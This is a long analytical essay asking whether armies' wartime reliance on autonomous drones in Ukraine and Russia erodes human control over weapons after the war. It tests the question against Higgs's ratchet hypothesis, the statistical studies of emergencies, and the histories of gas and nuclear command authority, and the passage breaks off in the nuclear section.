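# Do wartime autonomous weapons weaken human control after the war ends?

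## Autonomous weapons, human control and the claim that war erodes it

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Armies have used crude ones, such as landmines, for more than a century. Cheap cameras and computers now let a small drone do some of its own searching and aiming, and several of the armies adopting such drones fastest are at war. Diplomats have spent over a decade discussing limits, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The worry is that armies will keep letting machines do in peacetime what they allowed in an emergency. Judging whether this will happen requires knowing which decisions people hand over to machines.

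### One attack, decision by decision

In 2025 a Ukrainian drone pilot with the call sign Lipa attacked a suspected Russian drone team in Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). A surveillance drone had spotted signs of the team in warehouses at the village's edge. Another pilot had tried twice to hit the site with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jammers, which drown out the radio signal between pilot and drone, stopped both attempts. Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter that can finish an attack by itself, supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. His navigator, Bober, checked the camera picture against a digital map and agreed that they had found the right building. Lipa flipped a switch. On the way down the drone lost its link to the two men, but it kept its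 sensors on the building, corrected its speed and heading, and exploded against an outer wall. It is unclear whether it hurt anyone.

People made all four decisions in that attack. Lipa's unit chose the area when it sent him to those warehouses, and it chose the type of target, a position that an enemy drone team was using. Lipa and Bober picked the particular building. Lipa chose the moment, to within the seconds the dive took. The broken radio link changed none of these decisions, but it meant nobody could reverse them after the switch, even if a farmer had walked out of the building.

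Now take away the antenna altogether. In July 2026 Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) described a version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone made of plywood, that carries only a camera and an onboard computer. It navigates, searches for a target and makes its final run with no operator link at all. People still decide to launch it, and people wrote the software that tells it what to look for. The computer does the rest. Older weapons divide the same four decisions in other ways:

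| Weapon | Area | Type of target | Individual target | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee at Borysivka | The unit | The unit | Pilot and navigator | Pilot |
| Ship's gun against incoming missiles, in automatic mode | Crew, by switching it on | Designers and crew | Software; crew can cancel | Software; crew can cancel |
| Molniya without a control link | Launch crew | Whoever prepared the software | Onboard computer | Onboard computer |
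| Landmine | Whoever lays it | Designer of the fuse | Whoever sets it off | Whoever sets it off |

These arrangements are usually described as having a human in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can stop an attack that the machine begins. A human out of the loop does neither. The ship's gun has people on the loop, while the Molniya and the mine have them out of it. Borysivka is a little harder to classify because two people approved the attack and then lost the power to stop it, so the labels describe moments in an attack better than they describe weapons.

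### Where the definition draws the line

The third and fourth columns of that table fit the definition of an autonomous weapon used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon strikes when sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it includes mines and some of the automatic guns that protect ships.

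A weapon that locks on to a target a person has already picked is not autonomous by the ICRC's definition, which leaves out most of what Ukrainian crews mean by AI. The common technique is terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch to its target. The Kyiv Independent explains that the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps heading for it after the link falters. The Bumblebee at Borysivka used this technique on a building, so it was not an autonomous weapon by that definition.

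However, the phrase "last mile" autonomy covers two different things, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Some weapons make the final choice of target within limits that people set beforehand. Others become autonomous only when the connection fails, and it then matters a great deal whether the software may look for its own target or only pursue the one it already has. An outsider may not be able to tell which kind a given weapon is. The Hornet, another drone from a Schmidt-backed company, hits Russian trucks far behind the front. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says that the Hornet can select a truck without a link to its pilot, but he also says that the precise role of AI is unclear. The manufacturer declined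 to comment.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area, finds a target and destroys itself in hitting it. Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, reports in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) that at least 15 militaries have them, and that the models built to attack people can stay airborne for between 15 minutes and six hours. Most makers advertise a human in or on the loop, but Bode finds that many of these drones appear to have a latent ability to attack without one. Whether such a drone is an autonomous weapon then depends on whether that ability is switched on.

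A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. According to Wood and colleagues, who draw on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, Israel's Lavender system gives each person in a database a risk score and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such software because a person still decides. That classification is correct, but it means that human control can weaken even in an army that has no autonomous weapons.

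Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that the ICRC's definition is too broad because it groups decades-old missile interceptors and landmines with the newest drones, and that regulators need finer categories. The US Defense Department's definition is nearly the same as the ICRC's, and expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. Narrow definitions have a worse fault, which is that they can exclude every existing weapon. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. No weapon of the time came close to meeting that standard. Judging whether human control has declined over the years requires a definition that stays the same, and the broad one is better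 for that purpose, even though it includes landmines.

### What makes human control meaningful

A person in the loop may still control very little. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with moving human control to the centre of the debate. A later background paper, Article 36 (2016), bases the idea on the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any meaningful sense.

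The second premise matters most because it rules out arrangements that look acceptable only on paper. In Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode gives an example from air defence in which the system presents a target and the supervisor sometimes has as little as ten seconds to approve or reject it. That is hardly enough time to check anything independently.

Article 36 listed four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and open enough for its users to understand. Users need accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings, including any civilians present. People must be able to judge and act in time, and to intervene if the weapon will operate for long. Finally, the commander and those who build and maintain the system must be accountable for the result. Later discussions usually reduce these elements to knowledge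 of the target and its setting, time to judge, the power to stop the attack, and a person who answers for what happens.

Lipa and Bober do fairly well on this test. They had imagery and a map, they took time over both, and it is clear who released the drone. They fall short only on the power to stop the attack, and only during the dive. How much that matters depends on the distance. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that sells a terminal guidance module, started with a lock range of 400 metres and had reached 2,000 by the summer of 2025, according to The New York Times. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the first distance in about 14 seconds and the second in 72, which is long enough for a street to fill with people. Article 36 argues more generally that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time of independent operation always mean less control.

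UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that people soon began to speak of meaningful human control without adding "over individual attacks", so that it could refer to weapons in general or to particular functions of them. The omission matters because the laws of war set duties for each attack: those who plan or decide on one must verify the target and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "attack". If a drone can hunt over a district all afternoon and its commander counts that as one attack, a single approval covers every strike. The ICRC avoids this problem by treating each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation, which obliges the commander to judge every possible strike before launch. In practice,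 a commander could do that only by keeping the area small and the time short.

United States policy, which dates from 2012, instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" because "appropriate" varies with the context, though the group conceded that any such adjective stays vague until governments define it. But an Article 36 briefing, quoted in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, lists "appropriate" and "human judgement" among the terms for the same or similar concepts.

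The difference between "judgment" and "control" probably matters more than the difference between "appropriate" and "meaningful". A commander can finish making a judgment before the weapon is launched, whereas control suggests something that continues afterward. An officer who studies a stretch of road, finds no civilians near it, and launches a drone with no antenna to receive further commands has exercised judgment, perhaps at an appropriate level. Article 36 would also ask how long the drone will fly and what happens if a bus turns onto the road. The two standards lead to much the same result for a dive of a few seconds, but they differ more as the flight gets longer.

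### Norms, doctrine and the claim about war

Governments can change their stated positions on autonomous weapons faster or slower than their forces change how they use them. A stated norm is what governments declare acceptable in treaties, resolutions and published policy. A practised norm is what armed forces come to treat as normal through what they build and do, even if it is unwritten. Doctrine is the written rules and concepts by which an armed force trains, buys and fights. It can lag behind practice or run ahead of it, and some of it is secret.

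Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that select and attack targets without a human. But Small Wars Journal (2026) relayed a claim by a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that ten drones had cut their communications, searched for targets and struck without anyone approving the attack. Kyiv has not confirmed it. If the claim is true, Ukraine's practice has changed while its stated norm has not.

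According to Bode, norms in practice have been drifting in this way for decades. Bode's 2025 paper uses open sources to examine air defence systems, loitering munitions and decision-support systems, and finds that in all three, people remain in or on the loop but have less and less ability to control what happens. Bode argues that states have come to accept this reduced control as adequate without ever deciding to. The argument is weakest where it infers belief from conduct. A crew that releases a drone because the enemy is about to jam it may see this only as a necessity, and while the jamming lasts, an observer has no good way to tell necessity from a new idea of what is normal. Peace would remove the necessity and so make it possible to tell the two apart.

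The claim that war erodes human control concerns what happens after the war ends. In wartime, jamming and the need for speed push armies to hand decisions to machines faster than anyone can write rules for it. The pressure eases when the war ends, but on this view some of the change remains, through norms, doctrine and exports. Soldiers and governments get used to brief approvals or none, and diplomats find it hard to outlaw what several armies already do. Wartime improvisations enter manuals, training courses and budgets, and officers build careers on them. Manufacturers offer combat-tested systems to countries that never faced the emergency. The result would be a ratchet, in which human control partly recovers after the war but stays weaker than it would otherwise have been. The ICRC similarly warns that without new law, emerging patterns in the research, development and use of these weapons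 "may become difficult to reverse". The war in Ukraine, the largest case, was still going on in December 2026, so nobody can yet observe what its armies will keep in peacetime.

Someone can believe that war erodes human control and still accept that some autonomous weapons are lawful. The ICRC wants a new treaty but does not consider all autonomous weapons unlawful. It says that armed forces mostly use today's autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under supervision. It would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain and weapons that target people, and it would restrict the rest. A navy that keeps its automatic guns after a war has not necessarily given up any human control worth keeping.

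The claim that war erodes human control concerns whether a person still has enough knowledge, time and authority to answer for an attack. An army could lose that control even as its weapons became more accurate, so the claim doesn't depend on whether human control is better for civilians. The New York Times points out that GPS-guided missiles and laser-guided bombs, with people choosing the targets, have often hit the wrong places and killed innocent people, frequently without anyone being held accountable. A drone that loses its link and crashes can also harm people below. But Ukrainian technicians told the newspaper that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Which does less harm probably depends on the weapon and the place, and could change as the software improves.

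## The ratchet hypothesis and how to test it

The idea that emergencies leave lasting changes is older than today's drones, and the first studies of it looked at public spending. *War-Related and Defense Expenditures* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961) charted British public spending per head and found that it peaked in each world war, then settled at a higher level than before. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs built a theory of government growth around the same pattern. He called it the ratchet, which is slightly misleading because a mechanical ratchet never slips back, while government in his theory always shrinks partway after a crisis.

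### Higgs's ratchet

Coyne, in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, sets out the five phases of the model. Government first grows at its ordinary rate. In a crisis, citizens call on the government to "do something", and it expands fast. The expansion then peaks. Next, the government gives up some of what it took on. Finally, ordinary growth resumes, but from a higher level than the old trend would have reached by then.

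Higgs insisted on two features of this curve that people often leave out when they talk loosely about ratchets. The retreat in the fourth phase has to be real, so a change that stays at its wartime peak does not fit. The gap between the actual path and the old trend also has to last indefinitely, presumably until the next crisis. If the old trend would have caught up after a few years, the crisis only sped up a change that was coming anyway.

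Higgs cared more about what governments have the authority to do than about how much they spend. A government that needs soldiers can hire them at the wage they ask, or it can draft them. He thought governments in a crisis turn to the draft, price controls and requisitioning because these hide the cost. Citizens can see what they pay in taxes, but hardly anyone adds up what conscripts and suppliers lose. The argument applies fairly well to weapons. A drone that has lost its link sends back no pictures of whom it hit, so its users learn less about the harm they do than pilots who watch the target until the last moment.

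Ideology, by which Higgs meant a fairly coherent set of beliefs about how society works, contributes to both the rise and the incomplete fall. People demand government action in a crisis only if they already expect the government to act, and living through the crisis then changes what they expect. Higgs compared this to a firm that switches to machinery. The firm gets better at using machines and stops improving its hand methods, so the switch becomes harder to undo each year. People under wartime controls likewise learned how to run them and more or less stopped learning how to do without them. They also noticed that elections went ahead on schedule and churches stayed open, and conservatives who had predicted tyranny lost their audience. Coyne adds that repealing some of the emergency measures reassures people that their freedoms are safe.

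All of this could happen to an army that hands targeting to software. Its crews would practise with the software every day, and fewer and fewer people would know how to choose targets without it. If a year of autonomous strikes produced no notorious massacre, warnings about them would seem exaggerated, even if nobody had been in a position to see one.

In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) argued that people who benefit from an emergency create the ratchet through their actions. These opportunists work inside and outside government, in every phase, through new staff, policies, agencies, statutes and court rulings. When the crisis ends, some of the agencies and laws remain, and courts continue to cite the rulings as precedents. Higgs accepted that officials may expand their powers for the noblest of motives.

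### Norms that nobody debated

Higgs's ratchet depends largely on public opinion, but the public knows very little about how an air defence crew works. Bode and the political scientist Hendrik Huelss describe a route that bypasses the public. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), they argue that scholars pay too much attention to broad principles and to norms that states deliberate over, and too little to "procedural norms", the working standards that emerge as armed forces develop and use weapons.

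An engineer might decide how many seconds a display gives an operator to approve a target, and instructors might then teach recruits to decide within that time. After some years, people would take approving an attack to mean deciding in those seconds. A diplomat could then truthfully say that his country keeps a human in the loop, even though no one had ever asked whether the time was enough.

Human control can also erode without a war, so slow drift is a rival explanation to the ratchet as well as a part of it. The slow loss of control that Bode found in air defence went on for decades, much of it in peacetime. If drift were the cause, control would decline steadily and wars would hardly change the pace. A ratchet would instead produce a sharp loss of control during a war and only a partial recovery afterwards. Comparing only the first and last years cannot distinguish the two.

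### What could keep the change in place

Several forces could stop an army from going all the way back, and each would leave different evidence.

| What holds the change in place | How it works after the war | Evidence that it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | The factory and the software already exist, so keeping the weapon is cheaper than rebuilding the old method | Budgets pay for upgrades, and nobody prices the alternative |
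| New offices and careers | Officers and officials owe their posts to a wartime unit | The unit survives, and its veterans run procurement |
| Suppliers who lobby | Firms that grew on wartime orders need peacetime ones | Company money goes into opposing restrictions |
| Training | Recruits learn only the new method, and those who knew the old one retire | Courses drop steps that people used to perform |
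| Rivals who copied the weapon | Giving it up alone looks dangerous | Planners justify it by the rival's stock |
| Changed ideas of what is normal | A very short approval, or none, no longer needs an excuse | Manuals present it as the standard method |

Past spending gives an army a sound reason to keep using autonomous drones, although economists usually consider it an error to let money already spent affect the next decision. Once the army has paid for the tooling, the next drone is cheap, whereas returning to human control means paying again for pilots and for radios that resist jamming.

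Careers are harder to see in the data. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs answers economists who look for the ratchet only in spending. He gives the example of Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war before the First World War and again during the Second, and calls him the human bridge between the imperialists of the late nineteenth century and the directors of the Cold War. A budget series would not show that Stimson carried his assumptions across forty years.

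Rivalry may be the strongest of the six. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, introduce a two-country version of the model, which Yonk and Alec Stamm apply to the United States and China since the 1970s. Each country's expansion is a crisis for the other, so neither has much chance to retreat, and the ratchet becomes more intense and more persistent. One pair of countries is too few to show how common this is. But Russia and Ukraine could plausibly each keep autonomous drones after a ceasefire because the other does, even if neither has come to think them acceptable.

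### The case against the ratchet

The best-known attack on the ratchet hypothesis came from two American law professors after September 11, 2001. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) defended courts' practice of deferring to the president in an emergency, and the ratchet was one of their opponents' two main arguments. They replied that nobody had identified a mechanism that lets emergency powers rise and then keeps them from falling. They also argued that the theory has to assume people are not very rational when they consent to emergency measures. In their view, long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than recurrent emergencies do, and believers in the ratchet ignore opposite trends, such as the rise of individual rights.

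Posner and Vermeule also doubted that a ratchet would necessarily be bad. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, they credited the American Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves and the Second World War with bringing women into the workforce, which had large consequences for relations between the sexes afterwards.

The complaint about mechanism has less force against weapons than against constitutional powers. A legislature can openly repeal a power it openly granted, but no parliament votes on how many seconds an operator gets to decide. The officers and firms who benefit when a weapon stays in service also act rationally when they defend it. *No Reason to Believe* (Cole 2008), law professor David Cole's review of a later book by Posner and Vermeule, gives a further reason to expect one-sided decisions. It argues that because people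 rely on the executive for their security, they should doubt its ability to give enough weight to liberty, and that courts therefore have strong reasons not to defer to it, especially in emergencies. Cole was writing about judicial review, but a defence ministry deciding after a war whether to restore human approval has the same bias, and courts rarely look at targeting procedures.

These replies don't answer the point about long-term trends. Cameras and processors get cheaper in peace as well as in war, and armies would probably have adopted some autonomy without the war in Ukraine. To show a ratchet, researchers need to estimate what would have happened anyway.

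Another difficulty is that an emergency can give decision-makers new information, or it can loosen the political constraints on things they already wanted to do. Tushnet draws this distinction, and Posner and Vermeule accept it. The attacks of 2001 showed that airline security had wrongly assumed that hijackers would not kill themselves, so changing the procedures was sensible. Similarly, an army might keep an autonomous weapon because the war showed that it killed fewer bystanders. That would be learning, even though human control would not have returned to its old trend.

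One way to separate the two is to ask the army for its evidence, but the evidence has to fit peacetime conditions. Evidence that software outperformed pilots whose signals were jammed does not show that it would outperform pilots with a clear signal.

### When is the war over?

"After the war" often doesn't refer to a specific date. Ronald Krebs, an American political scientist, argues in *In the Shadow of War* (2009) that research on conflict and democracy should separate three things the word "war" covers: the threat a country faces, the mobilisation of its people and economy, and the fighting itself. These don't always occur together. South Korea has faced a threat and kept a large conscript army since 1953 with little fighting, and the United States fought in Afghanistan for twenty years without drafting anyone.

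Fighting, mobilisation and the threat of attack all push armies towards autonomous weapons. Fighting exposes crews to jamming and losses, which make them want drones that can complete an attack without an operator. Mobilisation creates the factories and offices that support these weapons. The threat can outlast both. If Ukraine signed a ceasefire and kept its drones as autonomous as before, the reason might simply be that the Russian army was still across the line. The case for a ratchet would be much stronger if the autonomy remained after the threat had receded.

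The legal historian Mary Dudziak goes further in *War Time* (2012). She argues that the United States was at war for most of the twentieth century, counting the periods for which the armed forces awarded campaign medals, although Americans think of wartime as a temporary exception to ordinary rules. Measures adopted "for the duration" can therefore stay without anyone deciding to keep them. Anyone who wants to measure what remained ten years after a war must choose whether to count from the day the shooting paused, the troops left or the legal authority lapsed, and these dates can be years apart.

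### What the statistics show

Economists and political scientists have tested the ratchet hypothesis on measurable quantities, mostly government spending. In *War Making and State Making*, Rasler and Thompson (1985) used British figures from 1700 to 1980, American ones from 1792, French ones from 1815 and Japanese ones from 1878. They predicted each year's figure from earlier ones, then tested whether wars added permanent or temporary increases. Global wars, the most intensive and extensive kind, tended to cause abrupt, permanent increases in spending and taxation, while most wars between states caused temporary ones. For most of the world, the war in Ukraine probably belongs in the second group, though Ukraine's own mobilisation has been closer to that of a world war.

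The evidence for ratchets in American federal spending looks weaker after statistical corrections. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) saw apparent ratchets after the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. Once he allowed for war-related spending and for the similarity of each year's figure to the previous year's, the Second World War, the example most people think of first, no longer stood out clearly. Only the First World War and the Depression did, and both roughly coincided with a major change in underlying growth.

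Roel Beetsma and two co-authors found that American transfers, meaning payments such as pensions and benefits, rose more when defence spending fell after the Second World War than they had shrunk when defence spending rose. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2024), in *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US*, reran the analysis on the same data but separated booms, the years that followed growth of more than 1.58% in income per head, from downturns. The ratchet held in booms, but in downturns they found a reverse ratchet, in which a rise in defence spending went with higher transfers and lower revenue. The changes that outlast a war therefore depend partly on economic conditions unrelated to it.

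Higgs was concerned with government authority, and the study closest to that concern partly supports him. In *War and the growth of government*, O'Reilly and Powell (2015) examined all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that wars permanently widened the scope of government regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. Human control over weapons is also a matter of scope, because an army can let software choose targets without any change in its budget.

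Studies of emergency powers bear more directly on who decides, but they have a problem with cause and effect. The best-known one comes from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which rates the quality of democracy around the world. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. That increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies eroded without a state of emergency (an invented number), 7 in 100 would erode under one.

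*When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the first edition of the study, covered the same number of countries and the same years but gave 59%, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on the model. A democracy already in trouble may also be more likely to declare an emergency, in which case the emergency is partly a symptom of that trouble. And the headline result concerns what happens during emergencies, whereas the ratchet hypothesis is about what remains when they end.

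Written limits on these powers do not always hold either. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) collected 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13%, unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones. Surprisingly, a declaration was more likely to be unconstitutional where the rules required a second chamber of parliament to approve it. Governments in a hurry may skip a demanding procedure. If so, forces might also skip a strict rule on human approval when their radios are jammed.

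Bjørnskov and Voigt also studied natural disasters, which no government can start for its own purposes. They used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers, and in the worst disasters governments with such powers abused people's physical rights more. This was true whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so the declaration itself is very unlikely to be the cause. They left open how many years a country takes to return to its earlier state, which is the most important thing to measure when testing the ratchet hypothesis.

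These studies make a ratchet plausible after very large wars but far from automatic after smaller ones. None of them measures human control over weapons, and no comparable yearly series of it exists.

### Measuring what stays

A simple fraction can at least make different wars comparable. The retained share is the part of the wartime change that is still present afterwards:

retained share = (after − before) / (peak − before)

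The measure is zero if the wartime change fully reversed after the war and one if none of it did. In an invented example, an army records how often its weapons attack targets that no person chose. The second row shows what would have happened if the pre-war trend had continued.

| Invented figures | Before the war | Wartime peak | Ten years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with no human choice of target | 5% | 60% | 35% |
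| The same, on the pre-war trend | 5% | 15% | 20% |

The figure rose 55 percentage points during the war, from 5% to 60%. Ten years after the peak it was 35%, so 30 of those points remained and the retained share is 30/55, or 0.55. Even without a war, cheaper computers would have raised the figure to 15% at the time of the peak and 20% ten years later. The war therefore added only 45 points at the peak (60 minus 15), and 15 of them remained ten years later (35 minus 20). The net retained share is 15/45, or 0.33.

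The second figure answers the objection about trends, but it depends on a guess about how far autonomy would have risen without the war. If autonomy would have reached 30% anyway, the net share falls to 5/45, or 0.11. If it would have reached 35%, the net share is zero, and the war only brought the change forward. People can disagree about the ratchet in the same army solely because they disagree about that line of the table, so it is better to give a range for it than a single number.

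When the wartime change was small, a slight error in any measurement changes the fraction greatly. It can exceed one if the practice keeps spreading after the war, and fall below zero if the army ends up with more human control than it had before the war, as might happen after a scandal.

The percentage of attacks under human control means little in peacetime, because an army that has stopped fighting carries out few attacks or none. Peacetime measurements therefore have to come from the army's training, its purchases and what it authorises its crews to do. The earlier measurements have to use the same kind of evidence, or the fraction compares two different things. For most weapons no one has the numbers, so researchers should describe in words roughly how much human control returned.

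### Five readings for each case

A fair comparison needs the same five measurements for each technology, whether poison gas, radar or armed drones. One covers conditions before the war, including any trend already under way. Another covers the wartime peak, which is often the worst documented because people keep poor records of what they improvise and much of the rest is secret. The most important is taken about ten years after the fighting ends. By then most wartime contracts have run out and many of the conscripts and junior officers have left, so whatever remains probably has peacetime support. That measurement cannot be made for Ukraine yet, and nobody can say whether the current level of autonomy there is the peak.

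To explain the number, it also helps to know whether a new threat had appeared by the later reading and, where control returned, what forced the reversal. An army that kept a weapon while facing a new enemy is weaker evidence of a ratchet than one that kept it when it was safe. A reversal might follow a treaty, a public scandal, a court ruling, a weapon's failure or an enemy countermeasure, and only some of these could restore control over cheap drones. Higgs also required the gap to stay open, which takes more than ten years to confirm, so older cases can test his condition better than recent ones. American surveillance powers are useful for that reason, having grown and shrunk more than once since 1917.

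A study's choice of cases can determine its result. In 2026 the Israel Democracy Institute published a study that traced how emergency powers and the language of emergency had contributed to the decline of five stable democracies. Such a study can show how the damage happens but not how often, because it leaves out countries that declared an emergency and recovered.

Researchers can make the same mistake with weapons, because those that armies kept are still in service, with manuals, manufacturers and historians, while those they dropped are easy to forget. A list made up of radar-guided guns and armed drones would make the ratchet look inevitable. A fair list has to include gas and landmines, which many governments gave up after their soldiers had used them on a vast scale. It should also include wars that changed little, and researchers have to choose the measure for each case before they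 see the numbers. Even then, they cannot estimate a probability from half a dozen cases picked because they are interesting.

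## Gas, nuclear weapons and landmines, 1915 to 2026

Governments used gas, atomic bombs and anti-personnel landmines in war and later accepted tighter limits on all of them, which the ratchet hypothesis has difficulty explaining. If wartime habits always lasted, gas would have been an ordinary weapon by 1940. Landmines are the most similar to today's drones because no person chooses the target. For gas and nuclear weapons, the question was whether soldiers could use them at all, and on whose order.

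### Gas and the taboo

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry more than 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French lines. Governments had agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to fire shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas, but the agreement arguably did not cover cylinders. Britain and France protested but soon used gas themselves. By 1918, gas shells were a routine part of artillery bombardments. Estimates usually put wartime gas use at more than 100,000 tonnes and gas casualties at about 1.3 million, including about 90,000 deaths, roughly 1% of the soldiers who died in the war.

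After the armistice, Britain and Spain used chemical weapons against enemies that could not reply in kind. According to The Trench, a research site on chemical and biological weapons, Britain used a new gas device against Bolshevik forces in Russia in 1919, and Spain used chemical agents against Berber rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 came out of a conference on the arms trade, where American delegates wanted to ban the export of gas. According to *Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925*, France suggested banning its use instead, and Poland had the ban extended to bacteriological weapons. The Protocol left governments free to make and store gas. Many also attached reservations, and Britain's allowed it to use gas against an enemy that broke the rules first. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, from an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, concludes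 that these reservations and the Protocol's contractual character made it an agreement not to use gas first. Japan and the United States had not ratified the Protocol when the Second World War began.

The main powers kept gas off the battlefields of Europe from 1939 to 1945, apart from a few local and disputed incidents, even though Germany had made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent its enemies did not know about. But the restraint was narrow. The Nazis murdered more than two million people in gas chambers, and Japan used gas in China. Italy had used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928.

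Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for why countries held back from using gas, and there is good evidence for it. Italy and Japan used gas against people who had none. When Winston Churchill asked his military planners in July 1944 to consider gassing Germany, they advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. German officials held back partly because they wrongly believed that the Allies also had nerve agents. But the United States did not use gas against Japan even in 1945, when Japan could hardly have retaliated.

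The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that fear and military usefulness do not explain why people treat gas differently from high explosive or flamethrowers. The Hague ban came before anyone had used gas on a large scale, so it was already forbidden when armies first encountered it. Between the wars, lurid predictions of gassed cities reinforced the feeling that any use would be unacceptable. A ban on a whole category is easier to keep than a limit on amounts, because everyone can see when someone breaks it.

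Jeffrey Legro, in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. Governments had tried to limit all three before the Second World War, and all carried a risk of retaliation, but only the limit on gas survived. Legro attributes this to military culture. The German navy wanted to use submarines and the Royal Air Force had built itself around bombers, but neither the British nor the German army had made gas part of how it meant to fight. His comparison covers few weapons and few countries, but it explains the difference between gas and bombing, which fear of retaliation alone cannot. It also suggests that restraint is most fragile when a service has organised itself around the weapon. In this respect, drone units in Ukraine and Russia are much closer to the bomber crews of 1940 than to the gas companies.

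Armies kept the institutions they had built for gas warfare. The US Army made its wartime gas service a permanent branch in 1920, and Porton Down, which Britain opened in 1916 for gas trials, is still a government laboratory. This fits the pattern Higgs described. But the habit of using gas against an equal enemy did not last.

Countries broke the taboo on gas in later wars, but it survived. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it on a large scale against Iran and then against its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja in 1988. BNB Legal's *Geneva Protocol 1925* describes how a conference in Paris in January 1989 reaffirmed the Protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning possession and requiring inspections. Its members finished destroying their declared stocks in July 2023. By then Syria's government had killed hundreds of people with sarin outside Damascus.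 In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies.

### Nuclear weapons: who may give the order

Control over the first atomic bombs was loose, and President Truman did not have to approve each attack. The order of 25 July 1945 gave American airmen a list of four Japanese cities and told them to drop the first bomb when the weather allowed after about 3 August, and further bombs as soon as those were ready. On 9 August the crew carrying the second bomb found its main target, Kokura, hidden by smoke and cloud, and flew on to Nagasaki. Washington had chosen the type of target and the list of cities, but which city was bombed and when depended on the weather and the crew's decisions. The next day Truman ordered that nobody was to drop another bomb without his express authority.

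His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, loosened this control in peacetime. By the mid-1950s Soviet bombers could reach American cities, and an attack might have killed the president or cut him off before he could give an order. Documents that the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, began publishing in 1998 show that from 1956 Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to fire nuclear weapons at attacking aircraft, and that by 1959 senior commanders also had instructions for retaliating if they could not reach him. Much the same reasoning supports letting a drone finish its attack after losing its link, since in both cases the person in charge may be unreachable.

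Control then tightened again, while the threat was at its worst. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs, guarded in at least one place by a single American sentry. In June 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe. The bombs would not arm without a code, which the crew did not hold. Lyndon Johnson narrowed the advance authority in 1968. Some officers objected that the code might never arrive in a war. People usually object to keeping a pilot in the loop for the same reason, because the enemy may jam communications.

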